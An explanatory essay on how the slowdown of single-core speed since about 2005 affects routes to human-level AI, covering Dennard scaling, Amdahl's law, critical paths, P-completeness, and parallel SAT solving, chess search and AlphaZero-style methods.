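# Which routes to human-level AI survive when hardware scaling slows

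## What stopped getting faster, and why does it matter more to some AI methods than to others?

Around 2005, single processor cores stopped getting much faster, and most of the growth in computing power since then has come from running more operations in parallel. The claim under study is that this change left fewer AI methods able to benefit from new hardware, because a method that needs a long chain of steps, each dependent on the one before, gains little from extra processors.

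Human-level AI means a system that does most intellectual work about as well as a skilled person. A route is a family of methods proposed for building one, such as symbolic reasoning, search, neural networks, reinforcement learning, simulated evolution or brain emulation. How much a route benefits from a machine depends on the machine's serial speed and parallel throughput. Serial speed is the number of dependent steps the machine completes per second, where each step needs the result of the one before. Parallel throughput is the total number of operations it completes per second, including those that run side by side. Until the early 2000s, serial speed rose so quickly that researchers could choose a method without asking which of the two it depended on.

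Here, a route survives a slowdown if it keeps benefiting from new hardware. A route that stops benefiting may still succeed through better algorithms, and nobody has shown that it cannot.

### Why clock rates levelled off

A processor works to the beat of a clock, and with each beat some of its transistors switch on or off. Switching costs energy, because a transistor has to charge or discharge a small electrical capacitance, and the chip has to get rid of that energy as heat. For a transistor that keeps switching, the power is proportional to

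capacitance × voltage² × frequency.

In 1974 the engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues worked out how this product changes when transistors shrink. Suppose every length falls to 0.7 of its former value and the supply voltage falls with it. Each transistor then takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on the chip. Capacitance drops to 0.7 and the square of the voltage to 0.49, so each switch uses about a third of the energy. Smaller transistors also switch faster, so the clock can run 1.4 times faster. Each transistor therefore uses about half its former power, and with twice as many of them, the chip runs no hotter than before. This pattern, called Dennard scaling, gave chip makers both more and faster transistors for some thirty years.

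Supply voltage stopped falling in proportion to transistor size. A transistor conducts when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold. The supply voltage has to stay well above that threshold for the transistor to switch quickly. Designers cannot keep lowering the threshold either, because a transistor with a very low threshold never turns off completely, and its leakage current grows exponentially as the threshold falls. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) describes the result as a minimum power per transistor, set by leakage current and threshold voltage, which does not shrink in proportion to the transistor. By then, designers had already made the easy reductions. Supply voltages had fallen from 5 volts to just under 1 volt in twenty years, according to Hennessy, Patterson and Kozyrakis (2026) in *Fundamentals of Quantitative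 Design and Analysis*, the opening chapter of the seventh edition of their textbook *Computer Architecture* (2025).

With the voltage stuck, the same shrink cuts energy per switch only to 0.7 of its previous value. Twice as many transistors at the old clock rate therefore need 1.4 times the power, and running the clock 1.4 times faster as well would bring the total to twice the original power. In practice, the voltage still fell a little. *Approximate Microprocessor Technology Trends*, a teaching note from Gustavus Adolphus College, gives the rule of thumb that each chip generation used to multiply the number of switching events per unit of energy by 2.8, and later only by 2. At the same power, the earlier improvement allowed twice as many transistors and a clock 1.4 times faster, while the later one allows only the extra transistors.

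For a while, chip makers accepted more heat. The Intel 80386 of the 1980s used about 2 watts. A recent Xeon server chip that Hennessy and colleagues cite uses 270 watts on a piece of silicon about 2.5 centimetres across, which is near the limit of what air can cool. The National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) named power as the main reason clock rates stalled, since faster clocks were possible but no longer worth the electricity and cooling they needed. In 2004 Intel cancelled its projects for faster single-core processors and, like its competitors, turned to putting several cores on each chip. Estimates of when Dennard scaling ended range from 2004 to about 2007, depending on which symptom is treated as decisive.

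The power formula also explains why the industry turned to adding cores. Lowering both voltage and clock rate by 15% cuts a core's power to about 61% of the original, because power depends on the square of the voltage times the clock rate (0.85³ ≈ 0.61). Two such cores together use about 1.2 times the original power and complete 1.7 times as many operations in the same time. Software that can be split between the two cores gets most of that speedup, while software that can't runs 15% slower than before.

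Another way to raise serial speed was to do more in each clock cycle. Modern cores look ahead in the program, find instructions that do not depend on each other and execute them together. To do this they have to predict which way the program will branch, which gets harder the further ahead they look. A core with sixty instructions in progress has about fifteen branches among them, and to waste no more than a tenth of its work it has to predict each one correctly 99.3% of the time. Few general programs are that predictable. According to the Gustavus note, doubling a core's logic transistors lets it do about 1.4 times as much work per cycle. Using the added transistors for a second core would double the throughput.

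### How much serial speed has grown, and how much throughput

The longest record of processor performance comes from SPEC, an industry consortium whose benchmark suites time a fixed set of real programs. Hennessy and colleagues link successive versions of its integer suite to compare each year's fastest microprocessors.

| Period | Performance growth per year | Clock rate growth per year |
|---|---|---|
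| 1978–1986 | about 25% | under 15% |
| 1986–2003 | 52% | almost 40% |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | about 0% |
| 2011–2015 | under 12% | about 0% (2% in short bursts) |
| 2015–2022 | 9% | about 0% (2% in short bursts) |

During these bursts, a chip exceeds its normal clock rate until it gets too warm. They help serial programs in particular, since the chip can switch off every core but one and give that core the whole power budget. Without the bursts, clock rates have not risen. The chart by Hennessy and colleagues shows one Intel Xeon at 3,200 MHz in 2003 and another at the same rate in 2022.

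Compounded, the growth rates give roughly a fifteenfold improvement between 2003 and 2022. At the earlier rate of 52% a year, it would have been nearly 3,000-fold. The table shows fairly clearly that the slowdown came from clock speed, which contributed almost 40% a year in the fast years but almost nothing since 2015. All other factors together contributed perhaps 9% a year in the fast years and have contributed about the same since 2015.

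Even the fifteenfold figure probably overstates the gain in serial speed. The record-holding machines since 2007 ran the benchmark with compilers that automatically split programs across several cores, so Hennessy and colleagues warn that single-core speed has become harder to gauge. Rupp, in *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data*, attributes the later gains on this benchmark primarily to such compilers, which spread loops over cores or over the wide arithmetic units inside one core. Programs that cannot be split, by hand or by compiler, have therefore gained less than the table shows.

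The new version of the suite will not settle the matter, because its headline scores mix serial speed with parallelism by design. Nine of the thirteen integer programs in its speed half now use several threads, or simultaneous streams of instructions, according to Madhav, Lee and colleagues (2026) in *SPEC CPU*. The four that still run as a single stream handle logic synthesis with formal verification, the layout of programmable chips, processor design simulation and network simulation. *Performance Characterization of SPEC CPU 2026 on AMD EPYC 9755 Processor* (2026) attributes such cases partly to algorithms that are hard to parallelise and partly to a lack of suitable test inputs, so some of the four may not be inherently serial.

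The evidence for the years after 2022 is patchier. AMD's desktop processors have topped out at 5.7 GHz since that year, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Zen 6 "Olympic Ridge" CPUs Could Clear 6 GHz* (2026). The article reports a rumour that the next generation would pass 6 GHz, a gain of about 5% in four years. Another leak, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Leaked 256-core Zen 6c EPYC CPU destroys Zen 5* (2026), suggests 24% more work per clock cycle than the previous generation. Early leaks are weak evidence, but if this one holds up, 24% over roughly two years is about 11% a year, close to the old trend.

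Overclockers run processors far beyond their rated clock speed for sport. In May 2026, one of them reached 9,206 MHz on a single core under liquid helium (Hofer, 2026, *9206 MHz*). The 2014 record was 8,723 MHz, so even with a hand-picked chip and cooling close to absolute zero, the record rose less than 6% in twelve years.

Throughput has kept rising. Most AI computing now runs on accelerators, chips such as graphics processors that have thousands of simple arithmetic units instead of a few elaborate cores. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, reports a rate equivalent to about 35% a year. Epoch AI, the research institute that published the finding, gives about 20% a year for raw operations per second when introducing its hardware database, and attributes further gains to circuits specialised for matrix arithmetic and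 to shorter number formats. Some of the growth therefore depends on less precise arithmetic, which neural networks tolerate well but many other calculations do not.

The difference per chip is real but not enormous. Over ten years, growth of 9% a year gives a factor of 2.4, 20% a factor of 6, and 35% a factor of 20. Far more of the gap comes from the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) put the growth of AI computing capacity, counted in operations on 8-bit numbers, at 2.6 times in a single year as of November 2026, including both additional chips and better ones. The asymmetry that matters most for AI research is that a laboratory with a larger budget can buy almost unlimited throughput but cannot buy a core that is a thousand times faster, because nobody makes one.

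### Clock speed, Moore's law and throughput

Clock speed and transistor count are different quantities, though people often describe all of this as "the end of Moore's law". Clock speed is the number of cycles per second, and it levelled off because of power limits. Moore's law is about the number of transistors per chip, which Gordon Moore predicted in 1965 would double every year. In 1975 he changed the interval to two years. Chips got faster as they got denser for as long as Dennard scaling linked the two, and density kept rising for years after that link broke.

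Growth in transistor density has since slowed as well, though the estimated size of the slowdown depends on which chip is used to measure it. Hennessy and colleagues start from a 2010 Intel processor with 1.17 billion transistors, extrapolate to 106 billion for 2022, and compare that with the 20 billion in Apple's M2, a shortfall of a factor of five. But the M2 is a laptop chip. Several years earlier, Rupp had already counted 19 billion transistors in an AMD server processor and found that transistor counts were still following their exponential trend. There is little doubt that density growth has slowed, but it did so later and less sharply than growth in clock speed.

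Parallel throughput depends on density, clock speed, how much of each chip designers devote to arithmetic, and how many chips the buyer connects. It can keep rising after clock speed stops increasing, and for a time even after density does. Hennessy and colleagues estimate that a chip specialised for one class of computation can hold 10 to 1,000 times as many arithmetic units as a conventional processor, though the units are narrower. Designers can make the large gain from specialising only once, and throughput also has physical limits, which Jacob Cannell, who writes on the physics of computing, has described as a series of hardware barriers.

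Memory has followed a similar pattern, with bandwidth improving far more than latency. Bandwidth is the amount of data a memory delivers per second, and latency is the delay between requesting an item and receiving it. Between 1980 and 2021, the bandwidth of a memory module grew almost 4,000-fold, from 13 to 51,000 megabytes per second, while its latency fell by a factor of about five, from 225 to 46 nanoseconds. Bandwidth has also improved more than latency in networks and disks.

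Latency hardly matters when a program's data needs are known in advance, as in large matrix multiplications, because the program can request everything at once and receive the data in a steady stream. It matters much more when a program follows a chain of references through memory, because each item holds the address of the next and the program must wait for one before requesting another. Such a program could make about 4 million steps per second in 1980 and about 22 million in 2021, and the 4,000-fold gain in bandwidth does not help it. A core running at 5 GHz waits about 230 cycles for each item. Caches, the small fast memories on the chip, hide much of this delay when a program keeps returning to the same data, but they help least with large, irregular webs of references.

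### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

If new hardware means more processors, the next thing to ask is how much faster a given program runs on them. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, gave the basic rule in 1967. Let *s* be the share of a program's running time, on one processor, that cannot be split, and let *N* be the number of processors. The serial part takes as long as ever and the rest shrinks to an *N*th, so

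speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*) / *N*).

If 5% of the program is serial and it runs on 1,024 processors, the denominator is 0.05 + 0.95/1,024, or about 0.051, and the program runs 19.6 times faster than on one processor. No number of processors could make it more than 20 times faster. Nearly all of the processors are idle nearly all of the time, because only one can work on the serial part.

Well-parallelised software can do much better than this example. *SPEC CPU2026* (2026), a study of the new benchmark suite, reports that the suite's best-scaling programs ran on average 82.1 times faster with 144 threads than with one. By Amdahl's formula, that corresponds to a serial share of about 0.5%, which would still limit the speedup to roughly 190 times. This estimate is rough because real programs also lose time when cores compete for memory or wait for each other's messages. Those losses tend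 to grow with the number of processors, so if anything the formula overestimates the possible speedup.

In 1988 John Gustafson, who was working with a machine of 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories, objected that scientists do not use large computers in the way Amdahl assumed. Given a bigger machine they rarely run the old problem in less time. They run a bigger problem in the same time: a finer grid in a weather model, say, or more particles in a simulation. If the serial part (reading the input, setting up, writing the result) stays the same while the parallel part grows with the machine, the right comparison is with the time that the bigger problem would have taken on one processor. Let *s* now be the serial share of the running time on the parallel machine. The speed-up is

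*s* + (1 − *s*) × *N*,

which for 5% and 1,024 processors comes to about 973.

The two results, 20 and 973, are consistent because the 5% is a share of different totals. Gustafson's enlarged problem would take 973 units of time on a single processor, and the serial part would take 0.05 of those units, or about 0.005%. With that share, Amdahl's formula also gives 973. Amdahl assumes that people want the same answer sooner, while Gustafson assumes that they want a larger answer in the same time.

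Much of the disagreement about AI methods is over whether Gustafson's reply applies to them. It does if a larger version of the problem is worth solving and the serial part doesn't grow with the problem. Neural networks with more connections, trained on more examples, have often been worth having. But being able to check a thousand other proofs at the same time doesn't improve a proof that needs ten thousand steps, each depending on the one before.

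### Work and critical path

Amdahl's law divides a program into a part that can be split perfectly across processors and a part that can't be split at all. To compare families of algorithms, computer scientists use a finer description, a graph of operations with an arrow from each operation to those that need its result. The total number of operations is called the work. The longest chain of arrows is called the critical path, and the computation can't finish in less time than this chain takes, no matter how many processors it uses.

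Work and critical path together also give a guarantee in the other direction. If the processors never sit idle while an operation is ready to run, and one ignores delays in communication, then

time ≤ work / processors + critical path,

with time counted in steps of one operation each. The argument is short. At any step either all processors are busy or some are not. Steps with all processors busy can number at most work divided by processors, since after that no work remains. When some processor is idle, every operation that was ready is already running, so the longest remaining chain gets shorter by one, and this can happen only as often as the critical path is long.

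Two methods might each need a trillion operations and run on processors that complete a billion operations per second. The first has a critical path of a million operations. It might score a vast number of candidate designs independently and then pick the best. The second has a critical path of a hundred billion operations, perhaps because it simulates a process moment by moment and can run only about ten operations in parallel at each moment.

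| Machine | Short critical path | Long critical path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 processor | 1,000 seconds | 1,000 seconds |
| 1,000 processors | about 1 second | about 100 seconds |
| 1,000,000 processors | at most 0.002 seconds | about 100 seconds |
| 1,000 processors, each twice as fast | about 0.5 seconds | about 50 seconds |

The two methods run equally fast on one processor, so a researcher in 1990 would have had no hardware reason to prefer either. With a thousand times as many processors, the method with the short path runs a thousand times faster, and the method with the long path runs about ten times faster. Another thousandfold increase doesn't speed up the long-path method at all. It would run faster only if each step did, and the industry has stopped delivering faster steps.

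Dividing a method's work by its critical path gives the number of processors it can use well, which here is a million in one case and ten in the other. Every method has such a limit, and what matters for each route is whether the limit is above or below the size of the machines people can build. That can change as machines grow.

A long critical path may also come from the algorithm rather than the problem. Adding up a billion numbers in a simple loop takes a billion dependent steps, since each addition needs the running total. Adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on takes the same number of additions but only thirty parallel rounds. Much of the history of parallel computing consists of discoveries like this one, which is a good reason to be cautious about calling any method permanently serial.

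### Problems that seem to have no fast parallel solution

Researchers can use complexity theory, the part of computer science that studies how hard problems are, to study whether a shortcut like the one for addition always exists. In this theory, a parallel solution counts as fast if the number of processors grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size and the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the logarithm of that size. For a problem with a billion elements, the logarithm to base two is about 30, so a fast solution could mean 30 or 900 steps rather than a billion.

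The circuit value problem is the textbook example of a problem that seems to resist parallel speedup. The task is to determine whether a circuit of logic gates (AND, OR and NOT) outputs true or false, given its wiring and input values. A single processor does this easily by evaluating each gate after the gates that feed it. Many processors can evaluate all the gates in a layer at once, which helps greatly when the circuit has few layers. But a circuit of a billion gates may have close to a billion layers, and no one knows a general method for evaluating such circuits much faster than layer by layer.

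In 1975 Richard Ladner proved that a fast parallel procedure can translate any problem that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time into a circuit value problem. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A fast parallel solution for circuits would therefore give a fast parallel solution for every problem in this very large class. Problems with this property are called P-complete, and researchers have found many more since. When computer scientists call a problem inherently serial, they usually mean that it is P-complete.

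Most theorists believe that P-complete problems have no fast parallel solution, but no one has proved it. They believe it because decades of attempts have produced no such method, and because it would be astonishing if every tractable computation could be done in a few parallel rounds.

P-completeness also covers less than "inherently serial" suggests. It concerns the worst case, so a problem can be P-complete even if most instances that come up in practice have few dependent steps in sequence and parallelize well. It also concerns exact answers. A system that only has to be right most of the time may find a faster method, although for some of these problems even a good approximation is P-complete. The theoretical standard of speed is also far stricter than the engineering one. A method that cut a trillion dependent steps to a million would fail the theoretical standard but transform the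 field that used it. A proof of P-completeness is therefore a reason to expect difficulty in parallelizing a problem, but it doesn't settle whether a route to human-level AI will work. The same caveats apply to the Serial Scaling Hypothesis, a recent argument that progress in AI depends on serial computation as well as parallel.

### Three verdicts

With these tools, we can roughly sort the routes into three groups. A route *keeps gaining* if the algorithms its researchers already use have a short critical path relative to their total work, so that a bigger machine can either finish sooner or take on a larger problem worth solving. It *gains if reformulated* when the algorithms in use have a long critical path but a different algorithm for the same purpose does not, as with the sum in pairs. Reformulation usually means doing more total work, accepting an approximate answer instead of an exact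 one, or losing a property that made the method attractive. A route *stalls* when no one has found such an algorithm and more processors barely help.

A stalled route still gains from hardware, since serial speed growing at 9% a year doubles about every eight years, and it also gains from any improvements its researchers make to their algorithms. But it competes for money and talent with routes whose computing power grows several times faster, so a method that matched its rivals on 1990 machines can fall far behind without getting any worse.

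How much the slowdown matters can also depend on the task. A data centre can run ten thousand copies of a serial program at once, each on a different problem, and its total output rises accordingly. This helps a company with ten thousand separate customers. It also helps when the copies can try different approaches to one problem and only one of them has to succeed. But extra copies don't speed up work on a single problem that takes a long chain of thought that can't be divided among them.

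## What happened to symbolic reasoning and game-tree search?

Symbolic reasoning means deriving conclusions from facts and rules written in a formal language. In the early 1980s many researchers considered it the most promising route to human-level AI, and two well-funded projects built parallel machines for it about twenty years before clock rates levelled off.

### Parallel machines for AI in the 1980s

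Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982. Its planners wanted a machine for logic programming, in which a program is a set of axioms and running it means proving a statement from them. A typical workstation performed about 100,000 logical inferences per second, and the project aimed for between 100 million and 1 billion by having many processors work together. By 1994 it had spent almost 57 billion yen (about $320 million) and produced five working parallel machines and a language for programming them, KL1, but it failed commercially.

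The Connection Machine grew out of Danny Hillis's doctoral research at MIT. His company, Thinking Machines, released the first model in 1986, with up to 65,536 simple processors that each handled one bit at a time. All of them carried out the same instruction simultaneously on different data. Hillis intended the machine for AI, but customers mostly used the later models for scientific simulation, and the company went bankrupt in 1994.

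The usual explanation for both failures is that ordinary processors improved so quickly that nobody needed special ones. By the growth rates from Hennessy and colleagues, 25% a year until 1986 and 52% a year after that, a single processor became roughly 30 times faster between 1982 and 1992. That would have taken a workstation from 100,000 inferences per second to about 3 million, about a thirtieth of the project's lower target. A parallel machine that met its target on useful programs would still have been much faster.

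So serial progress is only part of the explanation, and software seems to be much of the rest. Prolog, the best-known logic language, tries one rule and, if that leads nowhere, backs up and tries another. When several rules applied in KL1, the machine instead committed to one and discarded the others. This made the processors easier to coordinate but removed the automatic search that had made logic programming attractive for AI.

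The explanation fits the Connection Machine better. In 1991 Thinking Machines replaced the machine's custom one-bit processors with SPARC chips, the kind found in Sun's workstations. The new model still connected many processors in parallel.

### How a SAT solver works

Symbolic reasoning kept developing on serial machines, and one of its most successful tools is the SAT (satisfiability) solver. It takes a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of its alternatives to be true, such as "the pump is off or the valve is open". The solver either finds true-or-false values that satisfy every clause or proves that none exist. Engineers use SAT solvers to verify chips and software, and mathematicians have settled open problems with them.

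Suppose the clauses are "not A, or B", "not B, or not C, or D" and "not C, or not D". The solver guesses that A is true, and the first clause then forces B to be true, a step called propagation. Next the solver guesses that C is true. The second clause then forces D to be true and the third forces it to be false, which is a conflict. The solver traces the conflict back to B and C, records a new clause, "not B, or not C", and withdraws its guess about C. It will never again try making B and C both true, whatever it guesses about the other variables. On a large problem, the solver repeats this cycle millions of times.

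The cycle is serial in two ways. Each learned clause influences the next guess, so the solver can't make a good thousandth guess until it has dealt with the earlier conflicts. Propagation is also serial, because one forced value may force another. A parallel machine could handle long chains of these steps quickly if every rule had a single condition ("if A, then B"), because it would only need to check whether a path leads from one fact to another. But rules with two conditions ("if A and B, then C") can represent the gates of a logic circuit, so deriving all their consequences is P-complete, meaning that it probably has no fast parallel solution in the worst case.

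Real problems are often easier than the worst case, but propagation is also slowed by memory access. The standard method tracks only two entries in each clause and doesn't check the clause again until one of them becomes false. This saves a lot of work, but it makes the processor jump around in memory, and memory latency has improved little. Graphics processors (GPUs) work best when thousands of arithmetic units do the same thing to neighbouring data. Two attempts to propagate on GPUs reported speedups of up to 15 and 6.7 times, but only over programs on ordinary processors that scan all the clauses. *SAT Sampling at Scale via GPU-based Boolean Constraint Propagation* (2026) notes that none of the earlier SAT work it surveys reports beating the standard method on an ordinary processor.

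### What parallel SAT solvers gain

One way to parallelise a SAT solver is to split the problem. Fixing ten variables in every possible combination gives 1,024 smaller problems that separate processors can work on. In 2016 Marijn Heule and colleagues used a refined version of this method to prove that any colouring of the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 in two colours must contain three numbers of the same colour satisfying a² + b² = c². They split the problem into about a million parts, which worked because they had tuned the splitting to that problem. On unfamiliar problems, a bad split often produces one trivial part and another as hard as the original.

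The more successful general method is to run many solvers on the whole problem and let them exchange learned clauses. A clause that one solver learns saves the others from exploring the same dead end. *MallobSat* (Schreiber and Sanders, 2024) tested a solver of this kind on 400 problems from the 2021 SAT Competition, with five minutes per problem. Speedups were calculated on the problems that both it and the best sequential solver of the 2022 competition could solve, with the sequential solver given up to 32 hours per problem.

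| Cores | Problems solved in 5 minutes | Median speedup | Speedup in total running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sequential solver) | 154 | – | – |
| 24 | 257 | 6.5 | 12 |
| 384 | 321 | 19 | 63 |
| 768 | 328 | 25 | 105 |
| 3,072 | 337 | 41 | 159 |

Going from 24 cores to 3,072 multiplies the hardware by 128 and the median speedup by about six. At the largest scale, the median speedup is 1.3% of what perfect splitting would give. This is still an advance on the previous best system, HordeSat, which had reached a median speedup of 13 on 2,048 cores.

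The speedup was much larger on hard problems than on easy ones. On the 40 problems that took the sequential solver more than an hour, the median speedup at 3,072 cores was 370, which is still only about 12% of the ideal. Gustafson's point about larger machines and larger problems therefore applies to SAT solving to some extent.

In 2013 George Katsirelos and colleagues examined proofs from sequential solvers and found clauses that every critical path runs through, so no number of processors could derive those proofs much faster. This gives a reason to expect a limit on parallel solving, but *A Review of Literature on Parallel Constraint Solving* (2018) points out that the argument assumes parallel solvers produce similar proofs to sequential ones, and that it may not apply to problems that have a solution. Schreiber and Sanders add that a parallel solver may find a different proof of similar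 size with fewer bottlenecks. Their own results are consistent with that, since problems without a solution kept benefiting from more cores up to 3,072, while the number of solved problems with a solution barely rose beyond 96 cores.

Another, more ordinary bottleneck is that in most parallel solvers, every core repeats the work of simplifying the formula before and during the search. Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and Biere, in *Streamlining Distributed SAT Solver Design*, found that the share of time spent on actual search fell from 86% on one core to 79% on 768. Turning simplification off on every core let the system solve 12 more of their 396 test problems, and having one core simplify while the others searched added another 19. Even so, on 400 other problems from the 2023 and 2024 competitions, their best average speedup at 3,072 cores was about 34, achieved with the older design.

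SAT solving gains from parallel hardware if the algorithm is reformulated. One such reformulation has parallel solvers exchange clauses. This has made it possible to solve problems that no sequential solver could finish, but most of the added computation is wasted.

### Old solvers on new machines

If hardware helps this little, more of the progress has to come from better algorithms. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) tested how much each had contributed over two decades. The experiment ran three solvers from 1996, 2001 and 2003 on a server bought in 2019, and three solvers from 2016 and 2019 on a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999. Every solver was given the same 200 problems, with 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory for each problem. All six solvers were sequential, so the experiment measures the effect of serial speed and memory rather than the number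 of cores.

| | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers, average share solved | 26% | 40% |
| New solvers, average share solved | 47% | 96% |

The new solvers on the old machine did slightly better on average. The two teams tied at 124 problems each, counting every problem that at least one team member solved. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware.

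Individual results varied widely around the averages. On the faster machine, siege, the 2003 solver, solved 93 problems instead of 37, while Grasp, the 1996 solver, solved only 76 instead of 73. Fichte and colleagues also warn that the result may not carry over to other problems. They chose problems small enough to fit in old hardware's memory, from a collection that developers had widely used to tune their solvers, which may have favoured the newer programs.

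The experiment's implications for the future are less encouraging than its headline result. At the growth rates in the SPEC record, single processors became perhaps 60 times faster between 1999 and 2019, with most of the gain before 2011. Twenty years of growth at 9% a year would make them less than six times faster, so a team of today's solvers would get a much smaller boost from running on 2039 machines.

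Algorithmic progress may have slowed too. On the 2019 machine, the 2008 version of the solver MiniSat solved 178 problems, against 195 for the winner of the 2019 competition. On the 1999 machine, it beat that winner by 84 to 77. *GaloisSAT* (2026) reports that the winning solver of 2025 is only twice as fast as the winner of 2006, an earlier version of MiniSat. That claim comes from a paper promoting an alternative approach, and the scores on the 2019 machine are too close to the maximum of 200 to show much improvement. Still, both comparisons suggest that most of the gain came early.

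### Alpha-beta search and Deep Blue

A chess program looks ahead by building a tree of moves and replies. It scores the positions at the end of the tree, then works backwards, assuming each side picks its best move. With 35 legal moves per turn, looking eight moves ahead (four for each side) means scoring about 2.25 trillion positions. Each position can be scored independently, so the work of this plain search can be split almost perfectly across processors.

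Alpha-beta pruning gets the same answer with far less work. Suppose the program has found a move that leaves it a pawn ahead, then finds that a second move allows a reply that leaves it a pawn behind. It can drop the second move without examining the other replies, because the first move is better. If the program always happens to look at the best move first, the number of positions to score falls from *b*ᵈ to about 2*b*^(*d*/2), where *b* is the number of moves per turn and *d* is the depth. In the example, that is about 3 million positions.

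The saving from alpha-beta pruning depends on having the first move's result before searching the others. A processor that starts on the second move without waiting lacks the score to beat, so it examines replies that a serial program would have skipped. Abandoning pruning would still be far worse, because a machine would need about 750,000 processors searching without it to match one processor running alpha-beta with perfect move ordering.

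Most parallel chess programs search the first move at each point in the tree by itself to get a score to beat, then divide the remaining moves among processors. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran a parallel search on 30 ordinary processors and 480 custom chess chips. One processor searched the top of the tree and handed positions to the other 29, which searched deeper and passed the last few levels to the chips. Each chip had dedicated circuits for generating moves and scoring positions, and processed 2 to 2.5 million positions per second.

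Deep Blue's builders, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, measured how much faster its search ran with more chips. In quiet positions, 24 chips searched about 18 times faster than one, but only about 7 times faster in positions full of forcing moves, where pruning saves the most. They estimated that the full machine was 8% to 12% efficient, so its 480 chips searched about as fast as 40 to 60 perfectly efficient ones would. That was enough to win, partly because IBM was willing to build chips specifically for chess.

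Alpha-beta search also benefits from being reformulated, and its losses are similar to those of SAT solvers on hard problems. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, still uses alpha-beta, now with a small neural network to score positions.

### Monte Carlo tree search with a neural evaluator

A different way to use parallel hardware is to examine fewer positions and spend much more computation on each. In Monte Carlo tree search, the program repeatedly walks down the tree from the current position, choosing moves that have looked good so far or that it has hardly tried. At the end of each walk it adds a new position, estimates its value and updates the statistics along the path. In AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017 for chess, Go and shogi, a neural network estimates the value and suggests which moves to try.

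AlphaZero searched about 60,000 chess positions per second, roughly a thousandth as many as Stockfish at the time. Its walks through the game tree are still serial in principle, because each one uses statistics from earlier ones. But choosing a path takes few operations, while running the network takes far more, nearly all in matrix multiplications that suit parallel chips. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) gives about 4.12 million operations per position for a small network that plays the board game Hex.

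Programs can also start a new walk through the game tree before the previous one has finished. While the network is evaluating one position, the program temporarily counts that position as a loss, so the next walk goes somewhere else and the network can evaluate a batch of positions together. Some walks then have less information to go on than if each had waited for the one before. Training doesn't need this technique, because the program learns by playing against itself and can play thousands of separate games at once. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate those games.

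*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) provides the clearest measurements of how much extra search improves play. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces and each tries to connect their own two sides of the board. The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9, because an existing program could play perfectly up to that size and served as the standard. Training a near-perfect player for the largest board took just under three hours on a single graphics card.

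In the board game Hex, playing strength rose by about 500 Elo points (the rating scale used in chess) for each tenfold increase in training computation. A program with twice its opponent's computation won about two thirds of the games. Each step up in board size multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar results for Connect Four and Pentago.

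Jones then varied the amount of search during play, from trees of one position to trees of 512. Larger trees made the same network considerably stronger until the benefit levelled off. Training and search could also replace each other. With ten times as much training, the program needed about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well. This trade-off held until the program evaluated only the current position, without looking ahead.

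For hardware, this trade-off between training and search matters more than the ratings. Search during a game requires a chain of walks through the game tree, each depending on earlier ones, while self-play training consists largely of games that can run in parallel. A developer who can't make the search faster can train for longer and search less. It is uncertain how far this extends beyond small board games. Jones did each training run on one graphics card and got much of the parallelism in evaluation from playing many matches at once, so the experiment doesn't show how well the search for a single move would run in parallel on a large machine. With that reservation, tree search with a neural evaluator keeps improving.

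### Trying every program

Some methods parallelise almost perfectly but are still far too slow to be practical. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a method for solving any problem whose answers a computer can check. It runs every possible program, shortest first, and gives each a share of the time that halves with every extra bit of length. If a program of *L* bits finds the answer in *t* steps, the search finds it within about 2ᴸ × *t* steps in total. No method that finds answers by running a fixed program can beat this by more than a constant factor, but that factor is 2ᴸ, which doubles with every extra bit of program length.

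The programs don't depend on one another, so *N* processors cut the time to about 2ᴸ × *t* / *N*, until *N* approaches 2ᴸ and only the *t* steps of the successful program remain. But each extra bit of length doubles the number of programs, so doubling the processors extends the search by only one bit. A machine that could try a billion billion programs would cover every program up to about 60 bits, or less than eight letters of ordinary text. Reaching programs of 100 letters would take about 740 more doublings of the processors. Even if computing capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the rate in Epoch AI's recent figure, the search would gain only 1.4 bits a year.

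Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s as an ideal method of prediction, has the same problem. It combines the predictions of every program that would reproduce the data seen so far, giving shorter programs more weight. No computer can carry it out exactly, because there is no general way to tell whether a running program will ever produce more output. Approximations limit the length and running time of the programs, but the computation they need still grows exponentially. Practical versions restrict the search to a narrow class of predictors that a computer can combine efficiently, and so lose the generality that made the ideal appealing.

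Under the definitions used here, program enumeration keeps improving as hardware grows, since it needs no new algorithm to use more processors, but it improves far too slowly to matter. Playing strength in Hex also rises only with the logarithm of computation, but perfect play required only a few factors of ten more computation, while program enumeration would need hundreds of factors of ten more to reach its goal.

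### Neural proposers with symbolic checkers

A search needs fewer attempts if it orders candidates by something better than program length. Suppose a neural network, trained on earlier solutions, suggests the right program or proof once in a million attempts. A million is about 2²⁰, so the search is effectively 20 bits deep, however long the answer is. Doubling the hardware still adds only one bit to the depth that can be searched in a given time, but 20 bits is within reach of a data centre. The attempts are independent and a symbolic program can reject the wrong ones, so the network doesn't have to be reliable.

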